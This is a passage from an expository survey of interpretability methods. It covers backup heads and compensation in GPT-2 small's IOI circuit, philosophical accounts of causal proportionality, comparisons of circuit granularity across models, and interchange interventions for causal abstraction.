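*Conditional Co-Ablation*, from July 2026, uses compensation to find backup components. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and looks for heads that matter more once S is gone. The method has six steps:

1. Run the model normally and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate head u by itself and record the change in the logits, δ(u).
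3. Ablate all of S together and take the resulting logits as a new baseline.
4. Ablate each candidate along with S and record the change from the new baseline, δ(u | S).
5. Calculate the size E of each change. This is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the normal run, and averaged over prompts.
6. Rank the candidates by E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u)).

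Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. If ablating a backup head changes one logit by 0.2 while S is present and by 2 after S is removed, the variances are 0.01 and 1, and the head scores 0.99. A head whose ablation changes that logit by 2 in both conditions scores 0, regardless of its importance.

The researchers tested the method on the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small and measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head of any other kind. An AUC of 0.5 is what chance would give.

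| Ranking method | Zero | Mean | Resample | Matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

The result is therefore stable across replacement values, but it depends on comparing the two conditions. With zero ablation, ranking heads only by their effect after the loss of S gave an AUC of 0.758. To test whether the choice of S mattered, the researchers replaced the name movers with 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage, and the average AUC fell to 0.40.

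They also tested whether the top-ranked heads do the compensating. After ablating the name movers, they froze the top eight heads at their outputs from the normal run, so that these heads could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for freezing the eight known backups and 0.27 for freezing random heads. Adding the top eight to a circuit without backups also brought its response to the loss of the name movers closer to the full model's, reducing the gap from 0.47 to 0.24.

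Only eight of the 141 candidates are known backups, so a high AUC can coexist with many false positives, and only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were known backups. The benchmark is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct influence on the logits after ablating the name movers. Ranking heads by the change in that influence gives an AUC of 0.971. Correlating the size of each head's output with that of the name movers reaches 0.93 without any ablation, but ablating the heads selected this way reproduces the effect of losing the real backups less well.

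The evidence is weaker outside the IOI backups. In 12 tests on four mechanisms, the rank correlation between a head's score and its measured contribution to repair averaged only 0.12. The method also needs a primary set S to start from. In the OR network, single ablations give the researcher no reason to suspect A or B, so S would be empty.

### Searching over sets of components

When the primary set is unknown, ablating every combination of heads would require many tests, since even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an algorithm to find the sets worth testing. Each head has an adjustable score. At every step, the algorithm samples sets of heads, choosing high-scoring heads more often, and replaces their activations with activations from an alternative prompt. It then adjusts the scores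 so that the most damaging sets become more likely to be sampled. The sets start large so that a component and its backup can fall into the same one, then shrink during training, which helps separate the heads that matter from the rest.

The algorithm can also freeze some of the later heads at their normal outputs. Such frozen variables are called witnesses in the literature on actual causation, the study of what caused a particular event. They correspond to Billy's rock, which is held fixed at missing the bottle. In the IOI circuit, adding witnesses raises the effect of the name movers from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowers that of the backups from 0.74 to 0.60, so the name movers have the larger effect instead of the backups.

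Vaidyanathan and colleagues also propose two measures for a finished circuit, kill and net. Kill measures necessity by dividing the damage from patching the circuit by the damage from patching every candidate head. If patching the circuit lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, and patching every candidate head lowers it from 4 to −1, kill is 4/5 = 0.8. Net measures specificity by subtracting the circuit's average kill score on other tasks from its kill score on this one. If the circuit scores 0.2 and 0.4 on two other tasks, net is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The rest of the network can respond to the patching, so compensation lowers both scores.

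On five tasks in three models, the algorithm's circuits had better average scores on both measures than circuits from gradient-based rankings. The paper reports only that they did at least as well as circuits from exact ablation of one head at a time. The benefit from the witnesses also varied and was largest in Qwen3-1.7B. A drawback of freezing is that it combines an ablated early head with later heads that behave as they would without the ablation, a combination the network may never produce on ordinary inputs.

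### Ablations as doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a network can compensate for a loss without any backup switching on in response. On their account, some components constantly oppose a signal, and ablating the signal also removes their opposition.

They pair each prompt x with a partner x′ that calls for the opposite answer. A component has the activation a(x) on one and a(x′) on the other. Let m be the midpoint of these two activations, and let Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Replacing the activation on x with a value v then gives a dose of

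λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

If the component's activation is 5 on the prompt and 1 on its partner, m is 3 and Δ is −4.

| Replacement | v | Dose λ |
|---|---|---|
| None (normal activation) | 5 | +1 |
| Midpoint | 3 | 0 |
| Partner's activation | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.5 |

Zero ablation here reverses the signal, and by more than the partner prompt would. The dose from mean ablation depends on the pair. A reference mean of 3.4 gives a dose of 0.2 in this example, but for a pair with activations of 3.2 and 2.8 it gives a dose of 2, which makes the original signal stronger. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements gives a dose near +1 about half the time and near −1 the other half. These differences may account for some of the disagreement between ablation methods that Miller and colleagues found.

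The main experiment used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a range of doses and measured how much various later components contributed to the correct verdict at each one. They summarise a component's contribution as a straight line,

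E(λ) = own + γλ

where own is the contribution at a dose of 0 and γ is the slope. They call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

Suppose a counterweight has own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5. At the normal dose of +1 it contributes −0.3, so it opposes the correct verdict. Ablating the signal reduces the dose to 0 and raises the contribution to +0.2. A researcher who saw this rise of 0.5 might conclude that the component had switched on to compensate, even though the same line gives its contribution at both doses. If a component did switch on, its curve would stay flat until the signal fell below some level, then rise.

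Of the 81 later components the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. A nonzero slope doesn't show that the relation is linear. The evidence for linearity is that lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of the component's range. These doses lie between the fitted ones, so another smooth curve might have predicted the contributions equally well. The proportion of 68 out of 81 also can't be generalized to the whole network, because the researchers chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood.

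They repeated the experiment on the IOI circuit by giving doses to name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten heads they examined in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. The seven include only four of the eight backups that Wang and colleagues listed. Of the other four, 10.1 and 10.6 had slopes too close to zero to detect, and 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the name movers, so the intervention cannot affect them. The IOI result therefore supports the account much better for the negative name mover than for the backups.

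Other evidence suggests that the backups are already active in the normal model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating the name movers raises the backups' combined direct contribution to the logit difference from 0.57 to 1.68, and that the contribution rises gradually with the number of name movers ablated. A gradual rise from a starting point above zero fits a permanent coupling better than a single switch, but it isn't conclusive, because an average over eight heads and many prompts can rise smoothly even if each head switches abruptly. The positive starting value also shows that a counterweight need not oppose the answer overall, since a head can support the correct name and still have a negative slope.

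Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task in detail, and the response was linear only for doses between −1 and +1, levelling off beyond that. Ordinary ablations often fall outside this range, as mean-ablating head 9.6 did on 40% of prompt pairs. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that a component could have almost no connection to the signal in the normal model and become active only after an ablation. Their results do not rule this out.

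An account of the normal network can leave out a backup that does nothing until a researcher ablates something else. But if the backup is a counterweight, it affects the output on every ordinary run, and the account is incomplete without it.

### Necessity, minimality and intact mechanisms

A necessity score measures the part of a component's effect that the rest of the network can't make up for. The 5% drop after ablating the name movers supports the claim that GPT-2 small can do the task almost as well without them, but not that they contribute only 5% of the logit difference. To separate these claims, a researcher can repeat the ablation with later components and LayerNorm factors frozen. If the effect is large with freezing and small without it, something is compensating. A small effect in both cases suggests the component is unimportant but doesn't rule out overdetermination. In the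 OR network, freezing B at its normal value keeps it on, so only ablating A and B together shows that either matters.

Single ablations are still useful despite compensation. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components are usually far more important than the rest, so even a large reduction in their measured effects may not change which ones a researcher selects. Borderline components are more likely to be misjudged, because the amount of compensation varies between components. The problem may also be limited to certain kinds of heads. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that previous token and induction heads do not seem to have backups.

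Compensation makes the order of removal important when testing minimality. In the OR network, removing either A or B alone from the circuit {A, B} changes nothing, so both would seem unnecessary in a test that removes one component at a time. Once A is gone, however, B is necessary. The minimality test that Wang and colleagues use avoids this problem by first removing some other set K, so that A and B each pass when K contains the other. But heads that matter only after other parts of the circuit are removed also pass this test. Results are therefore more informative if they list the components that matter when K is empty separately from those that matter only after others are removed, and state K for each of the latter.

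Compensation is compatible with the requirement that an intervention leave other mechanisms intact, which philosophers call modularity, as long as the network's weights stay fixed. Modularity concerns how each component responds to its inputs, and an ablation changes the inputs to later components but not how they respond to them. A backup head computes the same function as before from a different residual stream, even if it switches on abruptly, and LayerNorm applies the same formula to a smaller vector. The mechanisms themselves can change in an injured brain, where surviving tissue may rewire itself, or in a network that a researcher retrains after the ablation. Without retraining, an ablation that triggers compensation can still be a proper intervention, and the effect it measures is the total effect. The component's contribution in the normal network is a separate quantity, and measuring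 it requires the direct effect or an experiment with the later components frozen.

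## Deciding what the right level of description would be

Compensation makes it harder to identify the cause of a behaviour. If several heads in GPT-2 small can supply the name "Mary", the cause of the answer could be head 9.9, the name movers as a group, or the name they write to the residual stream. All three meet Woodward's minimal condition, because changing any of them can change the output. Philosophers have proposed proportionality as a way to choose between such descriptions, but they disagree about whether it picks out a single level.

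### Yablo's pigeon

Stephen Yablo introduced proportionality in 1992. In his best-known example, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo holds that "red" describes the cause better than "scarlet" because the exact shade made no difference.

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, gives Yablo's definition. A property C is proportional to an effect E if it meets two conditions:

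- If the target had had any more general property without having C, E would not have occurred.
- If the target had had C without any particular more specific version of it, E would still have occurred.

Red meets both conditions. The pigeon would not have pecked at a target of another colour, and it would have pecked at a red target that was not scarlet. Scarlet therefore fails the first condition.

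Some philosophers conclude that the scarlet claim is false. Shapiro and Sober object that this reasoning would rule out obvious causes. Suppose Y depends on X, and both X = 3 and X = 22 lead to Y = 6. If X is 3, that value surely caused Y to be 6, even though 22 would have had the same effect. Woodward agrees, and treats proportionality as a matter of degree that makes some true causal claims more informative than others. On this view, a claim about a single head can be true even if a better description exists.

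In 2010 Woodward restated the idea in terms of variables. Ideally, the description of a cause should (a) give accurate information about the conditions under which each state of the effect would occur, and (b) give only that information, so that every change in the cause changes the effect.

### Franklin-Hall's objection

*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) argues that this criterion picks either no level or one too abstract to be useful. The argument starts from Woodward's view that anything with at least two possible values can be a cause variable.

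A variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan meets (a) and (b) just as well as one with the values red and not red. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so every change in the variable changes the effect. We can construct a similar variable for any event that depends on something by pairing the exact state that occurred with any other exact state that would have changed the outcome. The 2010 criterion therefore gives no reason to prefer the more general description.

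An obvious repair is to require that the variable cover all the ways in which the effect could come about, which Franklin-Hall calls exhaustivity. This favours red over scarlet–cyan, but it also favours overly broad causes. Suppose the pigeon would also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. "Red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" covers more possibilities than "red target", so exhaustivity favours it. By the same reasoning, ecologists should explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a single factor that includes floods, hunters, influenza and earthquakes as well as a rise in the number of foxes. No scientist explains things this way, and citing such a factor reveals very little about what happened.

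Franklin-Hall then considers adding stability as a requirement, since a cause that works by many routes depends on more background conditions. A coloured target needs light, while the smell of food may need moving air. This requirement favours narrower causes, but a broad cause can still meet it if we build the conditions into the variable, as in "red target in good light, or food in moving air". The resulting variable satisfies all three requirements and is even less informative. She concludes that interventionists need some further restriction on which variables are acceptable.

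### Replies about the choice of variables

Woodward accepts the scarlet–cyan counterexample and revised the criterion in 2018. Under the revised criterion, if several causal claims about the same effect meet the minimal condition, one should prefer those that more fully represent what the effect depends on, other things being equal. *Proportionality* (Woodward, 2021) distinguishes two faults in causal claims, asserting a dependence that does not exist and omitting one that does.

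| Cause variable | 2010 version | 2018 version |
|---|---|---|
| Red or not red | Meets (a) and (b) | Omits nothing about colour |
| Scarlet or not scarlet | Fails (a), if it implies that the pigeon ignores crimson | Omits the other reds |
| Exact shade, with a rule for which shades lead to pecking | Fails (b), because many changes of shade have no effect | Omits nothing about colour |
| Scarlet or cyan | Meets (a) and (b) | Omits every other colour |

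Woodward objects that the disjunctive cause merges two distinct variables, the target's colour and whether the pigeon is tickled. Variables are distinct if every combination of their values is logically possible, and the target can be red or not whether or not anyone tickles the pigeon. A blindfold would block the effect of colour but not the effect of tickling, and a model needs separate variables to represent this.

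Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, adds that an explanation should identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. "The target was red" identifies the colour, but "The target was red, or someone fed or tickled the pigeon" leaves unclear which of these to change.

McDonald's *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* treats proportionality as a constraint on the choice of variables, and adds that a variable must always take at least one of its values and can never take more than one. The scarlet–cyan variable usually fails the first requirement, because the target could be olive green. But the variable is acceptable if the target comes from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint. Whether a variable is acceptable therefore depends on which possibilities are under consideration.

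These replies answer the counterexamples, but much of Franklin-Hall's point still holds, because the replies need restrictions on variables as well as proportionality. Woodward offers no general account of when merging variables is legitimate. The test for distinctness is still useful for circuits. By this test, the three name movers are distinct variables, because a researcher can ablate any one of them alone. A single variable for the whole group would omit what happens when only one head is ablated, which is the case where compensation matters.

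### Conditional irrelevance

The 2018 version also explains when a researcher may leave out fine detail. Let X be a coarse variable, such as redness, and Z a finer one, such as shade. Z is conditionally irrelevant to the effect E, given X, if

1. some interventions on X change E, and some interventions on Z change E;
2. once an intervention has fixed X, no further change in Z that is compatible with that value of X changes E.

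Changing the shade from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking, so shade is relevant. But if the target stays red, changing scarlet to crimson has no effect on the pecking. The condition here is that every fine state compatible with the coarse state must have the same effect. This is stronger than multiple realizability, which requires only that some different fine states produce the same coarse state.

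The final LayerNorm in GPT-2 small rescales the residual stream, so doubling all 768 of the stream's entries leaves the logits essentially unchanged. The stream's original size is irrelevant to the output once the normalised vector is given.

Conditional irrelevance permits a coarse description but does not require one. The exact shade accounts for the pecking as fully as redness does, as long as it comes with a rule for which shades lead to pecking. Hitchcock (2021), in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, argues that the finer variable is sometimes better. Suppose a 32-pound picture falls from a hook that holds 20 pounds. One could explain the fall by saying that the picture weighs more than 20 pounds, or by saying that it weighs 32 pounds and that anything over 20 falls. The exact weight is useful in more causal models, because it also helps to predict the shipping cost and whether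 someone can lift the picture. Woodward accepts this and replies that different effects can require different levels of detail.

Irrelevance can also be approximate. The pressure of a dilute gas depends almost entirely on a few quantities such as temperature and volume, and the exact positions and speeds of its molecules matter only in extraordinarily rare arrangements. But Woodward expects many psychological phenomena to depend on neurobiological variables even when the psychological variables are fixed, so the best explanation would mix levels. An accurate account of a network might likewise combine a step in an algorithm with the behaviour of particular neurons.

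### Measuring proportionality in bits

Information theory provides a way to compare descriptions numerically. The entropy H(X) measures how many bits it takes, on average, to state the value of X. With n equally likely values it is log₂ n. The mutual information

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

is the amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y, where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains. For causal questions, an experimenter sets X by intervention, so a correlation that comes from a common cause does not count.

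Suppose the experimenter shows the pigeon four shades equally often: scarlet and crimson, which are red, and cyan and olive, which are not. Pecking then has an entropy of 1 bit. The target's shade and its redness each determine whether the pigeon pecks, so each carries 1 bit of information about pecking. But specifying the shade takes 2 bits, 1 more than specifying whether the target is red.

Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz proposed an information measure of proportionality in 2017. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* (Kinney and Lombrozo, 2021) presents it as mutual information alone, which is 1 bit for both shade and redness. *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation* (Gebharter and Eronen, 2023) describes the proposal as maximising I(Y; X) while also minimising H(X|Y), the uncertainty about the cause that remains once the effect is known.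 This version favours redness, because a peck shows that the target was red but leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which of two shades it was. It therefore penalises a description for containing too much detail, which mutual information alone does not.

Gebharter and Eronen combine the two aims in one score,

PROP = I(Y; X) / H(Y, X)

where H(Y, X) is the number of bits needed to state the cause and effect together. The score is 1 if each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect and vice versa.

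| Cause variable | Bits to state it | Bits about pecking | Bits left once pecking is known | PROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or not red | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exact shade | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Scarlet or not scarlet | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

The score does not solve Franklin-Hall's problem. If the experimenter uses only scarlet and cyan, the scarlet–cyan variable also scores 1. A variable that merges two causes can score 1 too. Suppose the target is red half the time, the experimenter independently tickles the pigeon half the time, and the pigeon pecks if either happens. The merged variable "red or tickled" scores 1, the two variables together score 0.41, and redness alone scores 0.21. The description that Woodward rejects has the highest score, so the researcher has to decide which variables are acceptable before calculating.

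The score also depends on how many values the researcher divides the fine variable into. With eight equally likely shades, four of them red, shade takes 3 bits to state and its score falls from 0.5 to 0.33, even though the pigeon behaves the same way. Network activations are continuous, so a researcher who sorts them into ever narrower bins can push the score of the full activation towards zero.

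### The causal information bottleneck

A related method searches for a good description instead of scoring a given list. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, start with a detailed variable X and look for a compressed version T that minimises

I(X; T) − β · I_c(Y | do(T))

The first term measures how much detail about X the description keeps. The causal information gain, I_c, measures how much interventions on T reduce uncertainty about the effect Y. The number β sets the weight of this gain relative to the first term.

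In the pigeon example, redness gives 1 − β and exact shade gives 2 − β, so redness is better than exact shade for every β. A constant description gives 0, because it keeps no detail and carries no information. The constant description is therefore best if β is below 1, and redness is best if β is above 1.

The older information bottleneck uses ordinary correlations, which can be misleading. Simoes and colleagues give the example of mutations common in wild strains of mice, which also tend to weigh less than laboratory strains. The older method would keep information about these mutations even if they had no effect on weight. In a network, it could keep information about a head whose output correlates with the answer but doesn't affect it.

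An experimenter can only make a target red by giving it a particular shade, so intervening on a coarse variable also requires choosing how to set the finer one. Simoes and colleagues average over the possible fine-grained interventions and, in practice, weight them equally before compression. The weights don't matter for redness, since every red shade leads to pecking, but they matter a lot for "not scarlet". With equal weights the pigeon pecks a third of the time, but if the experimenter always uses crimson, it pecks every time.

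Real systems can seldom be compressed without any loss. Gebharter and Eronen point out that a mental state might produce its effect with a probability of 0.7 when one brain state realises it and 0.69 when another does. Suppose the pigeon pecks at scarlet every time but at crimson only 90% of the time. Shade then scores higher than redness on mutual information alone, with 0.881 bits about pecking against 0.855, but redness still scores higher on PROP, by 0.75 to 0.42. With the bottleneck method, a variable with the values scarlet, crimson and neither becomes better than redness once β exceeds about 19.

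Kinney and Lombrozo argue that people's goals should settle such trade-offs. Someone who wants to avoid lung cancer may not need to know that one brand of cigarette is slightly worse than another. Woodward replied that these trade-offs are probably common, but doubted that there is a single correct standard for making them. A researcher who uses the bottleneck method should therefore choose β in advance, or report how the best description changes with it.

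### What a test on a network would need

A proportionality test on a network needs a set of candidate variables, a distribution of interventions over them, and a defined contrast in the output. Changing any of these can change the test's result.

The candidate descriptions might include a head's full activation, a subspace of it, and the name it carries. The winning description is only better than the others on the list. If redness is the right description but the list contains only the exact shade and "scarlet or not scarlet", the exact shade will be chosen. The researcher should therefore include at least one description coarser than the preferred one and one finer, and should not merge components that can fail separately.

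Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues show in *Measuring causal specificity* (2015) that a cause's specificity to its effect isn't well defined without a probability distribution over the cause's states. The same applies to proportionality. In the original pigeon example, "scarlet or not scarlet" scores 0.21. If the experimenter instead shows scarlet 49% of the time, crimson 1%, and cyan and olive 25% each, the score rises to 0.87. Gebharter and Eronen weight the states by how often they actually occur, which suits a claim about the network's ordinary behaviour. Equal weights are better for finding out what the mechanism can do, because they give rare states as much influence as common ones.

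An ordinary ablation tests very few of a component's possible states. Zero-ablating a head on one prompt compares its normal activation with zero, much as the scarlet–cyan variable compares two colours. Any description that distinguishes those two states fits the result equally well, so the ablation can't show which level of description is right. To find out, a researcher needs some interventions that change the coarse variable and others that change the fine detail while keeping the coarse variable fixed. Wang and colleagues made the first kind of intervention when they reversed GPT-2 small's preference by changing the position that the S-inhibition heads signal. To test whether position fully describes what these heads contribute, a researcher would also have to change the name while keeping the position fixed. Causal abstraction is a formal framework for such experiments.

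The choice of output contrast can reverse which description scores higher. If the pigeon pecks hard at scarlet and gently at crimson, and the experimenter records the force, the exact shade scores 0.75 and redness scores 0.67. *Mental Effects* (2024) considers the converse problem of how finely to describe the effect of a given cause.

In a network, changing which output is measured can completely reverse the scores. Imagine a simplified model that outputs whichever of 100 equally likely names one head writes. The researcher makes the head write the indirect object in half of the trials and the subject in the other half. If the measured output is the name the model gives, the identity of the written name scores 1 and its role as indirect object or subject scores 0. These scores swap if the measured output is whether the answer is correct.

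## Comparing heads, neurons, features and algorithms by experiment

Few experiments on neural networks vary a coarse variable separately from the detail beneath it, and researchers who compare levels of description rarely mention proportionality. They usually measure something related, such as whether the same parts of the network matter on every prompt, whether those parts matter more for one task than for others, or how few parts are enough to perform the task.

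The pigeon example connects these proxies to the criterion. The target has some colour on every trial, whether or not the pigeon pecks, so "the target is coloured" recurs but isn't specific to pecking. The exact shade is specific, but it may be scarlet on one trial and crimson on the next. Redness is present exactly when the pigeon pecks. By analogy, the right description of a network should recur across the prompts of one task and differ between tasks.

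### Measuring reuse, necessity and specificity

Michael Li and Nishant Subramani tested both properties in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (May 2026). They compared coarse circuits, made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, with circuits of individual MLP neurons. They used five models: two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B. Each model has 234 to 1,188 heads and blocks, and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

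Two gradient-based methods estimated each unit's effect. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) takes the difference between a unit's activations on the original prompt and on a corrupted one, and multiplies it by the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability, averaged over five points between the two prompts. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from layer to layer, and needs only one backward pass.

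For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the 10% of units with the highest scores form that prompt's circuit, Cᵢ. The task's circuit S contains every unit that appears in at least half of the prompt circuits. (Li and Subramani also tried other values for both thresholds.) They define

reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

necessity = [accuracy with control ablated − accuracy with S ablated] / accuracy with nothing ablated

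specificity gap for task A = drop in A from ablating A's circuit − average drop in A from ablating each other task's circuit

The control is a random set of units from outside the circuit, with the same number of each type as the circuit. Li and Subramani used zero ablation and measured accuracy on 200 separate prompts.

Suppose a model gets every addition problem right. Ablating the addition circuit lowers its accuracy to 40%, ablating the control lowers it to 90%, and ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits lowers it to 45% on average. Necessity is (90 − 40)/100 = 0.5. The specificity gap is the difference between the accuracy drops for the addition circuit and the other tasks' circuits, 60 − 55 = 5 percentage points. The addition circuit matters for addition, but the other tasks' circuits matter almost as much on average.

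### What recurs and what is specific

The results for the two levels were almost opposite.

| Measure | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity, zero ablation | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean necessity, mean ablation | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Mean specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
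| Mean specificity gap, mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Coarse circuits are like "coloured" in the pigeon example, and neuron circuits are like the exact shade. Neuron reuse stayed far below the reuse of heads and blocks at every circuit size from 1% to 30%, so the thousands of weak neurons in a top 10% can't be the only reason it is low. The contrast also doesn't depend on zero ablation. When Li and Subramani replaced activations with their means over corrupted prompts, the accuracy drops for coarse circuits correlated at 0.97 with those under zero ablation.

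Some circuits and models differ from the averages. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged, so that circuit is neither necessary nor specific. The average gap of 5.4 points for coarse circuits under RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, whose gaps were about 13 points. The other three models had gaps between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

Li and Subramani also separated the parts that two tasks' coarse circuits share from the parts that only one circuit contains, keeping only units that appear in every prompt's circuit. Ablating the shared parts did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the parts exclusive to one task generally damaged the other tasks about as much as that task. However, ablating the parts exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks. Coarse circuits therefore have some task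 specificity, but it is hard to see when the shared parts are included.

In Llama 3.2 3B, all six coarse circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One head attends mainly to the beginning-of-text token, and the other two attend to the tokens the task depends on, such as digits in addition. Li and Subramani suggest that the shared components do general-purpose work.

Coarse circuits also have high reuse and low specificity partly because there are few parts to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and the top 10% of its heads and blocks is 24 components. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits found with EAP-IG. A method that picked 24 of the 26 blocks at random for each prompt would have a reuse of 100%, since every block would appear in about 92% of the prompt circuits. Every task's circuit would then contain all 26 blocks, so the specificity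 gap would be zero, and no MLP blocks would be left for a matched control. The real circuits in the Gemma models also contain most of the blocks, so their necessity scores are hard to interpret.

A small specificity gap doesn't by itself show that a description is at the wrong level. Smoking causes heart disease as well as lung cancer, but it is still a proportional description of what causes lung cancer. Ablating an MLP block, however, removes everything the block computes, so harm to all six tasks doesn't show whether the tasks depend on the same part of its output.

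### When the method matters more than the task

The comparison also showed that the heads and blocks in a coarse circuit depended more on the attribution method than on the task, which should worry anyone who relies on a single method. For the same task, the coarse circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.23. Circuits found by the same method for two different tasks overlapped more, with an average of 0.56 for EAP-IG and about 0.38 for RelP.

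All three figures are well above the 0.05 expected for two random sets of this size. The two methods disagree partly because EAP-IG strongly favors MLP blocks, but even their scores for individual components had a rank correlation of only 0.36. Both methods approximate the effect of replacing an activation, so one may be considerably more accurate than the other, and the overlap cannot show which.

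Neuron circuits have less of this problem. Their overlap between methods was lower still, at 0.16, but circuits for different tasks overlapped even less, averaging at most 0.12 in any model. Changing the task therefore changes the circuit more than changing the method does, although the two methods still disagree about most of the neurons. A study that claims to have found a task's circuit should report both kinds of overlap. If the overlap between methods is lower than the overlap between tasks, the list of components is poor evidence about how the model performs that particular task.

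### Learned features

Learned features might combine the advantages of both levels. Researchers get these features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and treat each direction as a feature. Li and Subramani repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B, using a published set of autoencoders with 425,984 features. They call this comparison preliminary because it covers only one model.

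The features behaved much like neurons. Their mean reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model, and most of the difference came from addition. For heads and blocks, reuse was at least 91% on every task. The specificity gap, as a percentage of baseline accuracy, was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and blocks.

The IOI results suggest why reuse was low. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani ablated the top 10% of features for each individual prompt, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

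If one feature stands for "Mary" and another for "Anna", neither will recur on every prompt, even if the model follows the same procedure for both names. But the variable "name of the indirect object" would recur, with the features as its values. Low reuse of features may therefore mean that the researcher has listed a variable's values instead of finding the variable. Testing this requires a method that can treat many different activations as values of one variable.

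### Swapping one step of an algorithm

Causal abstraction provides a method for comparing algorithms with networks by experiment. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares studying a neural network to studying the weather or an economy, where large numbers of small variables interact in complicated ways. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

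A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates the test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S1, then adds the third, and that the hidden state L3 holds S1. For the input [1, 3, 5], S1 is 4 and the output is 9. For [4, 5, 6], S1 is 9 and the output is 15. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on [1, 3, 5] but replaces L3 with its activation from [4, 5, 6]. The same swap in the algorithm gives 9 + 5 = 14, so the network should also output 14 if the hypothesis is right.

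Other hypotheses about L3 mostly predict different outputs:

| What L3 contributes | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| The first number only | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| The total | 15 |
| Nothing | 9 |

Two of the hypotheses predict 12, so the researcher needs more pairs of inputs to tell them apart.

An ordinary ablation of L3 would show only that L3 matters. The swap also tests what L3 represents, and it can include the comparison that proportionality requires. The inputs [3, 1, 8] and [2, 2, 7] have the same S1 as [1, 3, 5], so replacing L3 with its activation from either one should leave the output at 9. These swaps change the pair of numbers that L3 is computed from (the detail) but keep their sum (the coarse variable) fixed. If the output changes, the network uses some information in L3 other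 than the sum, and the description "sum of the first two numbers" is incomplete.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still have a low IIA, because it may compute the answers differently from the algorithm. Chance performance depends on which input pairs are used. If half of the swaps leave the algorithm's answer unchanged, a hidden state that the network ignores will score 50%. It is therefore best to report IIA separately for swaps that should change the answer and swaps that should not.

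A variable may also be spread over many neurons. Researchers then use distributed alignment search, which learns an alignment map from the layer's activations to new coordinates. The map is usually a rotation, so each new coordinate corresponds to a direction in the original activation space. Researchers swap some of the new coordinates and convert the result back into activations.

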